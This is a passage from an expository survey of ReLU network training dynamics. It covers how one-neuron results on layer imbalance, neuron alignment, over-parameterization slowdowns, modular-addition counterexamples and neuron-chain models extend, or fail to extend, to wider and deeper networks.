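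The joint theorem also has weaknesses. Tinaz and colleagues describe the required initialization as moderately small, but the constant in their alignment lemma works out at about 10⁻³⁵⁷, too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. The growth phase requires a step size below 10⁻⁸, while their experiments used 0.1. The experiments suggest that only the proof needs values this small. The values still give a fair idea of how much harder the joint analysis is, even for two neurons and a linear target.

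Freezing the second layer can hurt performance even when its values are correct. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) used Adam to train students with one wide hidden layer. Fixing the output weights at the teacher's values made performance worse, apparently because the student was more likely to get stuck in local minima. When the output weights were trained too, the student still ended up with the teacher's values. Freezing probably hurts because it ties each student neuron to a particular teacher neuron before it matches any of them.

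### Later layers that correct earlier ones

In deeper networks, the main argument against layer-wise training goes back to Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*. They consider targets built up in levels, such as

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1·(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, an early layer would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a later layer would use that to build the squared term. But an early layer trained on its own fits as much of the whole target as it can with polynomials of degree four. It might learn something like (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which wrongly includes x₃. If training then freezes this layer, every later layer has to build on that error.

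In joint training, the later layers gradually learn the complicated term. This removes the term from the error used to train the early layer, which then returns to the simpler function. Allen-Zhu and Li call this *backward feature correction*. In their theorem, the error left in an early layer's features depends on the size of the first level of the target that the network has not yet learned, so learning each further level improves the earlier ones.

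"Backward Feature Correction" proves that a version of stochastic gradient descent on all layers learns certain hierarchical targets in polynomial time, and that kernel methods, which use fixed features, can't. It argues that layer-wise training should also fail on these targets, but doesn't prove it. The theorem assumes activations that square their input, targets in which each level matters much less than the one before, and a depth that grows more slowly than log log d. It doesn't conflict with Daniely's theorem, where the data supply correct labels for the simple levels, so an early layer is less likely to fit the complicated ones.

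In one experiment, researchers trained only the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, for 80 epochs (passes through the data), until its features stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together for another 120 epochs, the first layer's features visibly improved again. In two larger image classifiers, VGG-19 and WideResNet-34, layer-wise training was less accurate than joint training from the second hidden layer on. At moderate widths, adding layers beyond the third did not improve its accuracy.

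The AlexNet result shows that the best first layer depends on what follows it. It doesn't show that over-fitting to complicated signals was the cause, because the frozen later layers had never been trained and may have passed back poor error signals. Mansur and Zylberberg also found that very wide layers lose much less when trained alone, so the 2020 comparison doesn't fully extend to them. One plausible reason is that a wide layer has room to keep information that isn't useful yet.

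### When neither layer can go first

Nguyen and Barbier also study, without involving gradient descent, how much of each layer of a teacher network a student with unlimited computing power can recover. The teacher has two wide hidden layers and supplies noisy labels, and the student makes the best possible use of them. They conclude that the student can recover nothing until the number of examples reaches a constant times the number of weights in the first layer. At that point, the first layer and the most important neurons of the second become recoverable together, in a single jump.

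In their equations, if either layer's overlap with the teacher is zero, the other's must be zero too, so neither layer can be learned without the other. The second layer receives its inputs through the first, so if the student's first layer has no overlap with the teacher's, those inputs are pure noise. The labels, in turn, carry information about the first layer only through second-layer neurons that the student has partly learned.

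This result is narrower than that phrase suggests. Nguyen and Barbier derive it with heuristic methods from statistical physics and support it with simulations. They assume activations with no constant, linear or quadratic part, which excludes the ReLU. The result implies that, in this model, there is no amount of data from which a student could learn the first layer but not yet the second. It still allows a procedure that finds the layers one after the other once there is enough data for both.

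For gradient training, *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) proves a similar result for a small transformer that has to detect whether a given symbol occurs in a sequence. The transformer has an attention layer, which selects the relevant positions, and an output layer. Training either layer alone fails, and so does training attention and then the output layer. Training the output layer, then attention, then the output layer again succeeds to any required accuracy. The order of the stages can therefore decide whether a layer-wise proof exists, and an attempt may fail only because the theorist chose the wrong order.

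In joint training of the same transformer, the attention layer lags behind the output layer at first, but both finish converging at the same time. The three-phase theorem can't explain this, and according to the paper, an explanation would require analyzing the joint dynamics. In general, layer-by-layer proofs show that some gradient-based procedure can learn a task from a given amount of data, which is often what a theorist wants to know. They don't show whether joint training also succeeds, how long it takes or where it can stall, because these depend on how the layers change together.

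## From one neuron to many

A layer with m hidden neurons adds up their outputs:

x ↦ v₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + v_m·max(0, w_m·x)

Each neuron obeys the same training equations as the one-hidden-neuron network and preserves its own layer imbalance. The only difference is that the error eᵢ now depends on all the neurons, so neurons influence one another only through these errors. One-neuron theory therefore still applies to a neuron in a wider layer as long as the other neurons' contribution to the output is almost zero or hardly changes.

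### Very small weights make neurons independent

If every weight starts out tiny, the network's output is close to zero and the error on each example is just minus its label. The direction of neuron j then follows

dŵ_j/dt ≈ (v_j/‖w_j‖) · (the part of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ at right angles to w_j), summing only over examples with w_j·xᵢ > 0

The right-hand side does not involve any other neuron. If the layers are balanced, the factor v_j/‖w_j‖ is 1 or −1. A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the positively labelled inputs that activate it and away from the negatively labelled ones, and a neuron with a negative output weight does the opposite.

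This stage, known as *early alignment*, ends when the weights are no longer small. They grow exponentially, so a network that starts at scale ε has a time of order log(1/ε) in which to align. Earlier researchers mostly took the limit of vanishing ε, in which the equation is exact, and didn't check that the neurons finish turning in time. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, bound the time this turning takes for networks that classify inputs into two groups, labelled 1 and −1. They assume that the groups are well separated, meaning that the cosine of the angle between two inputs is at least some μ > 0 if their labels agree and at most −μ if they differ.

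Under this assumption, all neurons finish turning within a time of order (log n)/√μ, where n is the number of examples. By then, a neuron with a positive output weight is either dead or active on exactly the examples labelled 1. It can't die if it starts out active on at least one of those examples. The same holds for neurons with negative output weights, with the labels swapped. As long as each group has at least one live neuron, the loss then falls in proportion to 1/t, and the input weights end up pointing in roughly two directions.

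The weakness is the starting scale, which has to be of order exp(−(n/√μ)·log n). Ignoring constants, with μ = ¼ that is 10⁻²⁰ for 10 examples and 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for 100. The bound has this form because the loss sums over n examples, so the weights can grow at a rate proportional to n, and they have to stay small for a time of (log n)/√μ. In experiments on handwritten digits, Min and colleagues used an ordinary small Gaussian start, and the results agreed with the theory.

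Alignment is simpler if the inputs are Gaussian and the target is a linear function u·x. The average pull on a neuron is then ½vu whatever direction the neuron points, as in the two-neuron network that Tinaz and colleagues studied. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) extend that work to any width in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*. A perfect fit with two neurons requires one to point along u and the other along −u, but four or more neurons can fit the target perfectly without pointing along either. Two neurons with weights w and −w and output weights 1 and −1 add up to the linear function w·x, so one such pair along (½, ½) and another along (½, −½) reproduce the target x₁ exactly. None of these four neurons points along the target, but training would leave them unchanged because the error is zero for every input.

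Training avoids all of these solutions if the initialization is small enough. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that joint training, one example at a time on a fixed dataset, turns every neuron to within a small angle of u or −u and then fits the target. They assume that at least a quarter of the output weights are positive and at least a quarter are negative, and that every neuron starts within 120 degrees of the direction it will align with. The neurons stay aligned as they grow because those near u and those near −u are active on almost disjoint halves of the inputs, and neurons near the same direction tend to stabilise one another.

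The independent stage also largely determines how much each neuron contributes to the final function. Neurons on the same side grow at nearly the same rate, so their shares are roughly proportional to the initial value of (|v| + p)², where p is the component of w towards the neuron's destination. Two neurons with equal |v|, one with p = 0.1|v| and the other with p = −0.1|v|, end up with coefficients in a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Here one-neuron equations predict both the directions and the shares, because the other neurons only determine when the growth stops.

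### One new neuron among trained ones

A difference in speed can also isolate a neuron. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies fine-tuning, in which a network trained on one task continues training on a related one. The teacher has m + 1 neurons, with weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The student starts with m of these neurons correct, plus one new neuron with tiny weights in a random direction.

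They let the output weights train infinitely faster than the input weights, so every v always has its best value for the current directions. Since dv/dt = −w·G, w·G is zero at that value, so the pull on w has no component along w and the length of w never changes. The turning speed v/‖w‖ equals q/‖w‖², so for a given coefficient and pull, a neuron that is 100 times shorter turns 10,000 times as fast. In the limit where a new neuron's length goes to zero, it turns while the others stand still.

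This would reduce to learning a single ReLU neuron if the old neurons' output weights were also frozen, but they keep adjusting. At first they compensate for the missing neuron, so the new neuron's best output weight is only of order 1/m and its gradient is correspondingly weak. The new neuron therefore takes a time of order m to start converging exponentially. The adjustment also creates bad local minima, which don't exist when a single neuron learns from a single-neuron teacher. The input dimension d must be at least of order m² for the new neuron to start outside their basins of attraction with high probability.

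Finding only the new neuron takes less data. A number of examples proportional to d is enough, however many old neurons there are, whereas learning all m + 1 neurons from scratch takes at least on the order of md. In an experiment with m = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 examples, Boursier and Flammarion compared several ways of fine-tuning. Training both layers at the same rate brought the training loss almost to zero, but it distorted the old neurons and did worse on new data. When the first layer was trained at a much lower rate, the old neurons hardly changed and the network did much better. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't isolate the new neuron by itself, and the learning rates have to be chosen to do so.

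### Two students and two teachers

The simplest network in which student neurons must learn different teachers has two students and two teachers. In October 2026, Li and colleagues followed its training on unlimited Gaussian inputs. The teacher vectors u₁ and u₂ have length 1 and an angle α between them. All output weights are fixed at 1, and training changes only the student vectors w₁ and w₂.

From a very small start, each student at first responds to the sum of the teachers and ignores the other student. The combined pull turns each one towards the *bisector*, the direction halfway between u₁ and u₂. Once the students have lined up with it, both lengths grow at the same rate:

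d‖w₁‖/dt = d‖w₂‖/dt = g(α/2) − ½(‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖)

Here g is the target length defined earlier for a single neuron, so the total length approaches 2g(α/2). One-neuron theory therefore gives the direction and size of this collapsed state. For perpendicular teachers, the total is 1.51, and the loss has dropped from 0.66 to 0.09. Training would look nearly finished from the loss curve, although neither student resembles a teacher.

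The same theory would leave the students there for good, whereas in fact the collapsed state is unstable. Suppose the two students tilt away from the bisector by a small angle φ on opposite sides. Up to a common factor, the teachers pull each student back with strength

2φ · [(π − α/2) cos(α/2) − sin(α/2)]

and the other student pushes it outwards with strength

2φ · [(π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2)]

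The outward push arises because the other student already covers the middle, and it was negligible earlier only because that student's weight vector was short. The outward push is always stronger, so the tilt grows like e^(κt), with κ = 2 sin(α/2) / (π·g(α/2)), until each student reaches a different teacher. Tilts out of the plane of the two teachers grow at half this rate.

The separation can take a long time. If each starting weight has standard deviation σ and the students begin on opposite sides of the bisector, the time before they separate is about (1/κ − 1)·ln(1/σ) + ½ ln d, plus a constant that depends on α. For σ = 10⁻⁴, the first term is about 6 for perpendicular teachers and about 156 for teachers 10 degrees apart. In simulations, raising d lengthened the time before separation roughly as this formula predicts, but the time from separation to convergence barely changed.

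Li and colleagues also classify every point with zero gradient at which both students are nonzero. Each is either a perfect fit or a saddle, so there are no bad local minima. At a saddle, the students either both lie on the line through the bisector or lean symmetrically out of the teachers' plane. Unlike the saddles that Tinaz and colleagues found, these all have a direction in which the loss curves downwards, and gradient flow reaches the teachers from almost every starting point.

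The theorem covers only teachers at most 90 degrees apart. The angle between two random directions in high dimension is close to 90 degrees and equally likely to be above or below it, so the theorem excludes about half of random teacher pairs. The explanation for the initial collapse applies to wider angles, because the bisector remains the direction that correlates best with the two teachers up to about 127.5 degrees. Beyond that angle, the bisector is no longer even a local optimum.

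### Several students for one teacher

Extra neurons can also slow training. A single student neuron learns a single teacher neuron at an exponential rate when the inputs are Gaussian. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, train two or more students on the same teacher, again with output weights of 1. They prove that from a small random start the loss still goes to zero, but only in proportion to T⁻³, where T is the training time. They also prove a matching lower bound for gradient flow, so the slow rate isn't due to a loose upper bound.

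Two students placed as mirror images on either side of the teacher show where it comes from. Let the teacher u have length 1, and let each student make a small angle θ with it, so that their weights add up to exactly u. On inputs that activate both students, their sum is u·x and the error is zero. On inputs that activate neither, u·x is negative too, so the teacher is also inactive and the error is again zero. All of the error therefore sits in two thin wedges where exactly one student is active. The wedges contain a share of the inputs proportional to θ, and the error on them is also proportional to θ, so the pull towards the teacher is proportional to θ². Working out the constant gives

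dθ/dt ≈ −θ²/π, and therefore θ ≈ π/t in the long run

The loss is the squared error, of order θ², times the share of inputs with an error, of order θ. This gives θ³/(6π), or about 1.6/t³. By contrast, a lone student at angle θ has an error on nearly all of the inputs that activate it, so its pull is proportional to θ, and θ decays exponentially.

The table compares a lone student with a mirrored pair, both starting 0.1 radians from the teacher. The values come from these small-angle formulas.

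| Time | One student: angle, loss | Mirrored pair: angle, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7°, 2 × 10⁻³ | 5.7°, 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 0.04°, 10⁻⁷ | 4.3°, 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 30 | under 0.00001°, 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.9°, 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | practically 0°, practically 0 | 1.4°, 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The pair starts with the lower loss because its two errors cancel almost everywhere, but this cancellation also removes the signal that would correct the angles. A random start always leaves some disagreement of this kind between the students. Exceptions include students that are exact copies of one another, which act as one neuron and keep the exponential rate.

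Xu and Du's proof requires starting weights smaller than the teacher's by a factor of about n⁴²²⁶, where n is the number of student neurons. For two students, that factor is more than 10¹²⁷⁰. Their simulations used starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 and still showed the slowdown at every width they tried above one. In practice, the slowdown matters mainly to someone who needs a very small loss, since the network already computes nearly the right function when the slow stage begins.

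The result also depends on inputs that fall in the wedges. Chistikov and colleagues prove exponential convergence at any width on a finite dataset whose inputs all lie within 45 degrees of the teacher. Neurons close to the teacher are then active on every example, so no data fall where only some of them are active. That is probably why the two theorems give such different rates.

Chistikov and colleagues train both layers. While the weights are tiny, each neuron that has a positive output weight and is active on at least one example turns until it is active on all of them, adding examples in stages. Neurons with negative output weights turn away from the data until they are inactive on every example. The remaining neurons form a tight bundle that grows and turns until it reaches the teacher. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the bundle never splits. Chistikov and colleagues do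 this by confining its path to a region where the angles between its neurons can't increase. Li and colleagues study a case with two teachers, in which the bundle has to split.

For any fixed starting scale, the neurons in the bundle generally keep slightly different directions throughout training, and they align exactly only in the limit as that scale goes to zero. The permitted scale shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, as it does for early alignment. Width is hardly an obstacle. The theorem requires one active neuron with a positive output weight, and a random start with m neurons provides one with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m, which is over 99 per cent for 20 neurons. Training behaved in much the same way in experiments with larger starting scales, realistic step sizes and some inputs more than 45 degrees from the teacher.

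### Which neuron takes the feature

When one neuron would be enough, either several neurons or only one can end up aligned with the teacher's direction. Wang proved in August 2026 that the layer imbalances alone can determine which outcome occurs.

In the theorem, m students start with the same coefficient, 1/m, and the same direction, at most 60 degrees from a single teacher of length 1, so they all compute the same function. If they also have the same imbalance, they remain identical, and each ends up pointing along the teacher with coefficient 1/m. If instead one student has imbalance +D and all the others have −D, for a large enough D, the first ends up pointing along the teacher with coefficient 1, and the coefficients of the others go to zero. The two networks compute the same function as each other at the start of training and again at the end.

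Wang's main experiment uses eight students and D = 32. The speed factor for turning, v/‖w‖, starts at about 256 for the favoured student and 1/256 for each of the others. The favoured student therefore starts turning about 65,000 times as fast as the others, although all eight coefficients initially change at the same rate.

This head start lasts because the slower students can keep turning only while there is an error. The favoured student reaches the neighbourhood of the teacher in a time of order 1/D, and the loss then decays exponentially at a rate of order D. After that, the other students turn through a total angle of order 1/D². They still point in a wrong direction, where any nonzero coefficient would add to the loss, so their coefficients shrink to zero. Trained alone, each of them would have reached the teacher for any value of δ.

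The losing neurons still respond to half of the inputs, so they aren't dead, but their output weights have gone to zero and their responses have no effect. Conservation of the imbalance fixes the final sizes of the weights. With D = 32, each losing neuron ends with input weights of length about 5.7, while the one neuron that affects the output has input weights of length about 0.18 and an output weight of about 5.7. Someone who inspected only the first layer and removed the neurons with the smallest weights would delete the only useful neuron.

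Exact copies never occur in practice, and the value of D that the proof requires grows with the number of students. Wang shows that the favoured student still learns the teacher first if the starting directions, coefficients and imbalances differ slightly, and that the full result holds for gradient descent with small steps. A more realistic test used eight students with different directions, two teachers and inputs with ten coordinates. In all 20 repetitions, the two students given positive imbalances learned the teachers, whether those were students 1 and 4 or students 2 and 3. But starting direction also matters once the students aren't copies. When both favoured students started nearer the same teacher, they didn't always learn both teachers fully, because other students could keep part of the second one.

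### A neuron that picks no frequency

Researchers who try to explain what trained networks compute often describe them neuron by neuron. A popular test case is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden ReLU neurons on this task with p = 23. After training, each neuron's weights for the 23 possible inputs traced a single cosine wave, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. No neuron is accurate alone, but their errors cancel when the network adds their outputs.

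He and colleagues explain the pattern as a competition between frequencies within each neuron. Each neuron starts with all the frequencies at random strengths, and the one that is strongest and best aligned between the two layers outgrows the rest. Their proof treats the neurons as decoupled while the weights are small, and works mainly with the activation z² instead of the ReLU.

This suggested that a ReLU neuron trained alone might also settle on one frequency. The AI model Claude Fable 5, under the direction of Lionel Levine, drafted the open problem of whether this happens with probability 1 when the neuron starts out active on at least one pair (a, b) and trains on all p² pairs without weight decay. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that the probability is less than 1 for every prime p ≥ 5.

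The neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by a separate output weight for each possible answer. In the counterexample, only the pair (0, 0) activates it, and the output weight for the correct answer, 0, starts below the others. Training reduces the error by correcting the output weights and shrinking the neuron's activity at the same time, and a conserved quantity much like the layer imbalance determines which finishes first. With p = 23, if the output weights start wrong by more than about 0.72 times the neuron's input sum, the sum reaches zero first and the neuron dies. The one-hidden-neuron network fails in the same way when its imbalance is positive and v has the wrong sign.

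The dead neuron's weights have one value at 0 and another everywhere else. A spike like this contains all 11 frequencies in equal strength, so each has 1/11 of the total. Memana also gives a version, worked out with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the neuron stays alive. In this version, the correct output weight starts above the others, and the neuron memorises the answer for (0, 0) while its weights grow without limit. It outputs zero for every other pair, so with p = 23 the loss ends only 1/529 below that of random guessing. The direction of the weights again approaches an equal mixture of all frequencies.

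Both outcomes occur for a whole region of starting weights, and a Gaussian initialization falls in that region with positive probability. This refutes a probability-1 claim but doesn't show that the failure is common. A random neuron is typically active on about half of the pairs, and for p = 23 it would almost never start active on just one. The result doesn't contradict the experiments of He and colleagues, since they trained wide networks with weight decay.

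The single frequencies in wide networks can't follow simply from how any active ReLU neuron trains on modular addition, because some active neurons don't learn a single frequency. The result also depends on the starting weights and on which inputs activate the neuron. With the activation z², practically every input pair contributes to a neuron's gradient, so the gradient reflects the regular pattern of the whole addition table. A ReLU neuron that is active on only one pair receives no information about that pattern. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes the related point that a network that can represent modular addition with single frequencies won't necessarily learn them in training, and tries to derive the frequencies from statistics of the training data instead.

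The failure persists under gradient descent with a fixed step size and for smooth activations that are exactly zero for negative inputs. Memana's constructions all rely on that flat region, so it remains open whether the failure also occurs for activations such as softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU that is positive everywhere.

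## From one hidden layer to deep networks

In a deep network, a neuron's inputs change during training as the layers before it learn, and its effect on the output changes as the layers after it learn. The one-neuron models include neither change. Researchers still apply one-neuron results to deep networks by using the small network as a counterexample, relying on a symmetry that deep networks share, stacking single neurons into a chain, or looking for the same effects in experiments.

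### What a counterexample can rule out

Vardi and Shamir showed that no informative function of the weights predicts which zero-loss solution a single ReLU neuron reaches, and they expect similar difficulties in ReLU networks of any depth and width. This expectation assumes that larger networks contain the single neuron, and that a rule for larger networks must also cover the training runs in which they behave like one.

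For width, the first assumption is easy to check. If the incoming and outgoing weights of every hidden neuron but one start at zero, those neurons never move, because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights as a factor. The wide network then trains exactly like the one-hidden-neuron network. An R that predicted the endpoint of every run would have to cover these runs too, and on them it could express nothing beyond balance.

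The second assumption is weaker. No random initialization sets neurons to exactly zero, so a rule that covers only randomly initialized networks with, say, 1,000 hidden neurons doesn't apply to these runs, and the theorem can't refute it.

Extending the result to deeper networks is harder because extra trained layers change the path of training. Part of the argument still holds if the extra layers have one neuron each and all the output weights start at the same small positive value. In the three-example dataset, the example labeled zero can still only decrease the third weight, so that weight ends below zero if training converges. The theorem also requires the final value to stay away from zero as the starting weights shrink. Vardi and Shamir's simulations support this for one hidden layer, so their claim for deeper networks is plausible but not proved.

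Vardi and Shamir also argue that R can't in general be related to small norms or sparsity, since these properties should matter for a single hidden neuron too. This is right for the length of the weights and the number of zeros in w, but sparsity can also mean using few neurons or few different directions. A network with one hidden neuron always has one direction, unless it outputs zero everywhere, so the number of directions is constant at width one, as the theorem requires. In a wide network it can vary a great deal. Chistikov and colleagues found a setting in which training keeps the number of directions low, even when that means larger weights. The theorem leaves open whether such a count predicts the outcome of training more generally.

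Rules that cover only certain kinds of data can also hold. The counterexample requires a training example that influences training and then becomes inactive, which is impossible with some kinds of data. Anyone proposing such a rule has to say which data it covers and show that real data qualify.

The counterexample therefore rules out an exact R that does not depend on the data and holds for every network and every starting point. Positive results, however, can fail as soon as the network grows. For example, a single neuron is guaranteed to end at most twice as far from its starting point as the nearest solution is, but the proof breaks down even if the only change is to train v.

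### What the conserved imbalance determines

Du and colleagues proved the conservation of layer imbalance for deep ReLU networks from the beginning, so it needs no such extension. When all the weights start very small, conservation keeps each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors nearly equal in length, however large they grow. A layer therefore cannot stay small while its neighbours grow.

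Conservation still leaves most of the network undetermined. A fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 500 neurons and 10 outputs has about 2.04 million weights and 1,500 hidden neurons, so conservation supplies one equation for every 1,360 weights. In the one-hidden-neuron network, a single conserved number was enough because the only other unknowns were the coefficient and the direction, which describe the function directly. The counterpart of the coefficient and direction in a deep network is a list containing, for each path to an output, the product of the weights along it. Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number of paths in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, at about 10⁵³.

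The symmetry also depends on the architecture. Batch normalization, which many image networks use, rescales each neuron's input to a standard spread, so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant doesn't change the output. Gradient flow then keeps the length of the incoming weight vector constant. Smooth activations such as the SiLU don't have the exact symmetry.

Transformers often use gated units, which multiply a smooth function of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. The output is linear in the second sum, so multiplying the weights in that sum by a positive constant and dividing the outgoing weights by the same constant still leaves the output unchanged. Gradient flow therefore conserves the imbalance between those two sets of weights. It conserves no comparable quantity for the weights inside the smooth function.

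Lebeurrier and colleagues give a clear example of a toy result that doesn't carry over to larger models. Rescaling a network's weights changes the course of training but not the function the network computes, so it would be useful to know which rescaling is best. In toy examples, several natural criteria, including the smallest weights, the smallest gradient and the lowest curvature, give the same rescaling. In larger models they give different ones, so the toy examples can't show which criterion to use.

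The paper's own method, PathCond, is designed to imitate gradient descent on the path products without listing the paths. It needs only one number per weight, and then solves a convex problem with one unknown per hidden neuron. The whole calculation runs only once, before training, and took between 22 and 103 per cent as long as one training epoch.

On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks rescaled in this way reached 99 per cent training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs than the same networks without rescaling. The gain was largest with three hidden layers and shrank at higher learning rates. Rescaling raised a convolutional network's best test accuracy from 77 to 80 per cent. These networks included batch normalization, for which the symmetry takes a different form, so the theory doesn't fully account for the improvement.

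The benefit also depends on the network's layer widths and starting weights. PathCond has little to correct if all the layers are equally wide and the weights start at the usual size. It changes more when the widths differ or the starting weights are small. In tests on networks that compress and reconstruct images of digits, the gain grew with the amount of compression. A model with one neuron can't predict this because it has no layer widths to compare.

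### Chains of single neurons

The most direct way to add depth is to stack single neurons. *Magnitude and Angle Dynamics in Training Single ReLU Neurons* studies chains of the form

x ↦ v₁·max(0, v₂·max(0, … v_m·max(0, w·x) …))

with m output weights and m + 1 layers. The single neuron corresponds to m = 0 and the one-hidden-neuron network to m = 1.

Suppose the inner weights v₂, …, v_m are all positive. Every ReLU after the first then receives a number that is zero or positive and passes it on unchanged, so the chain computes

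v₁v₂…v_m · max(0, w·x)

If any inner weight is zero or negative, the output is zero on every input and training never starts. Gradient flow never changes the sign of an inner weight when v₁ is positive. A chain of ten layers has eight inner weights, so with random signs, the probability that all of them start positive is 1 in 256.

For Gaussian inputs and a balanced start, v₁, …, v_m and the length of w share a common value s throughout training. If the teacher is balanced too and has length 1, the equations become

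ds/dt = ½ s^m (g(θ) − s^(m+1))

dθ/dt = −s^(m−1) (π − θ) sin θ / 2π

where g is the same target as before. The push that turns w passes through all m output weights, which contributes a factor of s^m, and dividing by the length of w removes one factor. For the single neuron, s^(m−1) is 1/s, so short weights turn fast. With one output weight the size cancels, and with more than one, small weights turn slowly.

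Solving the equations gives the time the student needs to turn from 90 degrees to within 10 degrees of the teacher.

| Model | Starting at s = 0.1 | Starting at s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| One output weight | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Two output weights | 30 | 300 |
| Three output weights | 190 | 19,000 |

If the starting weights are ten times smaller, the single neuron trains about seven times as fast, but the chain with three output weights takes a hundred times as long to train.

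Part of the slowdown arises because chains of different depths start as different functions when they share the same s. With s = 0.01, a chain with three output weights has a coefficient of only 10⁻⁸. If every chain instead starts with a coefficient of 0.001, the factor s^(m−1) is 1 for one output weight, 0.1 for two and about 0.03 for three. It never falls below 0.001 however deep the chain is, so depth still slows the start, but by a limited amount.

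Depth affects the timing of early training much more than the path that s and θ follow. While the output is still negligible, s grows by the factor (2/π)(π − θ)/sin θ as the angle falls from 90 degrees to θ, whatever the depth. When s starts at 0.01, for example, it slightly more than triples by the time the angle reaches 30 degrees in every model in the table. Near the teacher, depth no longer slows the turning, and the angle decays like e^(−t/2) in every chain.

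The slow start also depends on the layers' weights being similar in size. In general, w turns at a rate proportional to v₁v₂…v_m/‖w‖. With three later weights of 1 and a w of length 0.01, this factor is 100, but if the later weights are also 0.01, it falls to 0.0001, a million times smaller. Short input weights therefore still speed up turning in a deep chain if the later weights aren't small too.

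Lee and colleagues conclude that small initial weights are a poor choice for deep networks if training speed matters, though they acknowledge that small weights also encourage networks to learn features. In a check on a more realistic network, with five layers and 50 neurons in each hidden layer, training again converged more slowly from small weights than from large ones, even though the small-weight run used a learning rate eight times as high. This supports the general trend but not the specific exponent. The problem mostly doesn't arise in practice, because standard initializations make the weights large enough that signals don't fade from layer to layer.

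A chain has many layers but gains almost nothing from them. Its function still has a single flat boundary, and every neuron in it is active on the same inputs. With just two neurons in the first layer, a second-layer neuron can do something new. Let the first layer compute max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), and let the next neuron compute

max(0, max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂))

This neuron is active where x₁ is positive and larger than x₂, a wedge of 135 degrees. No neuron that reads the inputs directly and has no bias can be active on exactly a region of this shape. If the first layer's weights change, the wedge changes shape, and so does the set of examples the second-layer neuron learns from. The chain leaves out this process, by which deep networks build features out of simpler ones.

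Biases prevent the exact collapse to one ReLU. For example, max(0, 1 − max(0, z)) equals 1 for negative z, falls linearly to 0 at z = 1 and stays there. But a chain with biases still depends on the input only through w·x, so it can't combine two features either.

### Growing a deep network from a chain

In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) start from a chain and add neurons one at a time. Their method is based on *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, a description of how networks train from very small initial weights. The loss often stays flat for a long time, drops sharply and then flattens again. On each plateau the weights are near a saddle point, and many hidden neurons still have incoming and outgoing weights close to zero.

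The first plateau, near the origin, behaves like the chain. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. For networks that scale this way, Kumar and Haupt's earlier work shows that weights starting at size ε take time of order 1/ε^(L−2) to converge in direction. A chain with m output weights has L = m + 1, so this power of the starting size matches the one in the table.

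Later plateaus are closer to the one-hidden-neuron network. Suppose some neurons have already learned part of the task and the others are still tiny. Kumar and Haupt show that, to leading order, each tiny neuron then adds its own separate term to the output, and connections between two tiny neurons don't matter. For a ReLU neuron in the last hidden layer, the term is

v·max(0, w·h)

where h lists the outputs of the trained neurons in the layer below. This is a one-hidden-neuron network with h as its input, and it learns from the errors that the trained neurons leave. A tiny neuron in an earlier layer has several outgoing weights, and the trained layers above determine how each of them affects the output. Even there, each term depends on only one new neuron.

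This is the most convincing link between one neuron and a deep network, because the simplification follows from the state of the network and doesn't require removing neurons from the model. It also explains why width can help, since more tiny neurons provide more independent starting points, and under suitable conditions the neurons that can reduce the error fastest outgrow the rest.

However, the theorem doesn't cover the ReLU. It requires an activation that is either linear or smoother than the ReLU, such as a ReLU raised to at least the fourth power. It also assumes that the trained neurons on their own sit at a local minimum of the loss, and that the loss rises steeply enough around that minimum to keep them there.

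Kumar and Haupt tested the ReLU experimentally on a three-layer network with ten neurons in each hidden layer. They started it near a saddle point where nine of the ten had almost no weight. After 6,000 steps the loss had hardly changed, but the small weights had converged in direction. The weights of several first-layer neurons had grown more than the others, and all pointed in the same direction, so a single neuron could have replaced those neurons.

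The Neuron Pursuit algorithm is a training method based on this picture. It begins with one neuron in each layer and trains this chain by gradient descent. It then adds a neuron, choosing its layer and starting weights, trains the enlarged network, and repeats. Unlike layer-wise training, it never freezes early features, because each stage trains all the neurons in the network.

Kumar and Haupt report experiments in which the algorithm learns successfully. This is evidence that deep networks can grow in this way, but ordinary training might work differently. They did see gradient descent move from one saddle point to the next in their runs, but no one has yet proved that it does so throughout the training of a deep network.

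### Testing imbalance in deep networks

A single ReLU neuron's input weight vector turns faster when it is shorter and the output weight is larger. Kunin and colleagues tested whether the same change helps deep networks learn features. They divided the first layer's initial weights by a number α, so α = 1 is the standard initialization and a larger α makes the first layer learn faster. In networks without normalization, they also multiplied the last layer's initial weights by α, which keeps the network's initial function the same.

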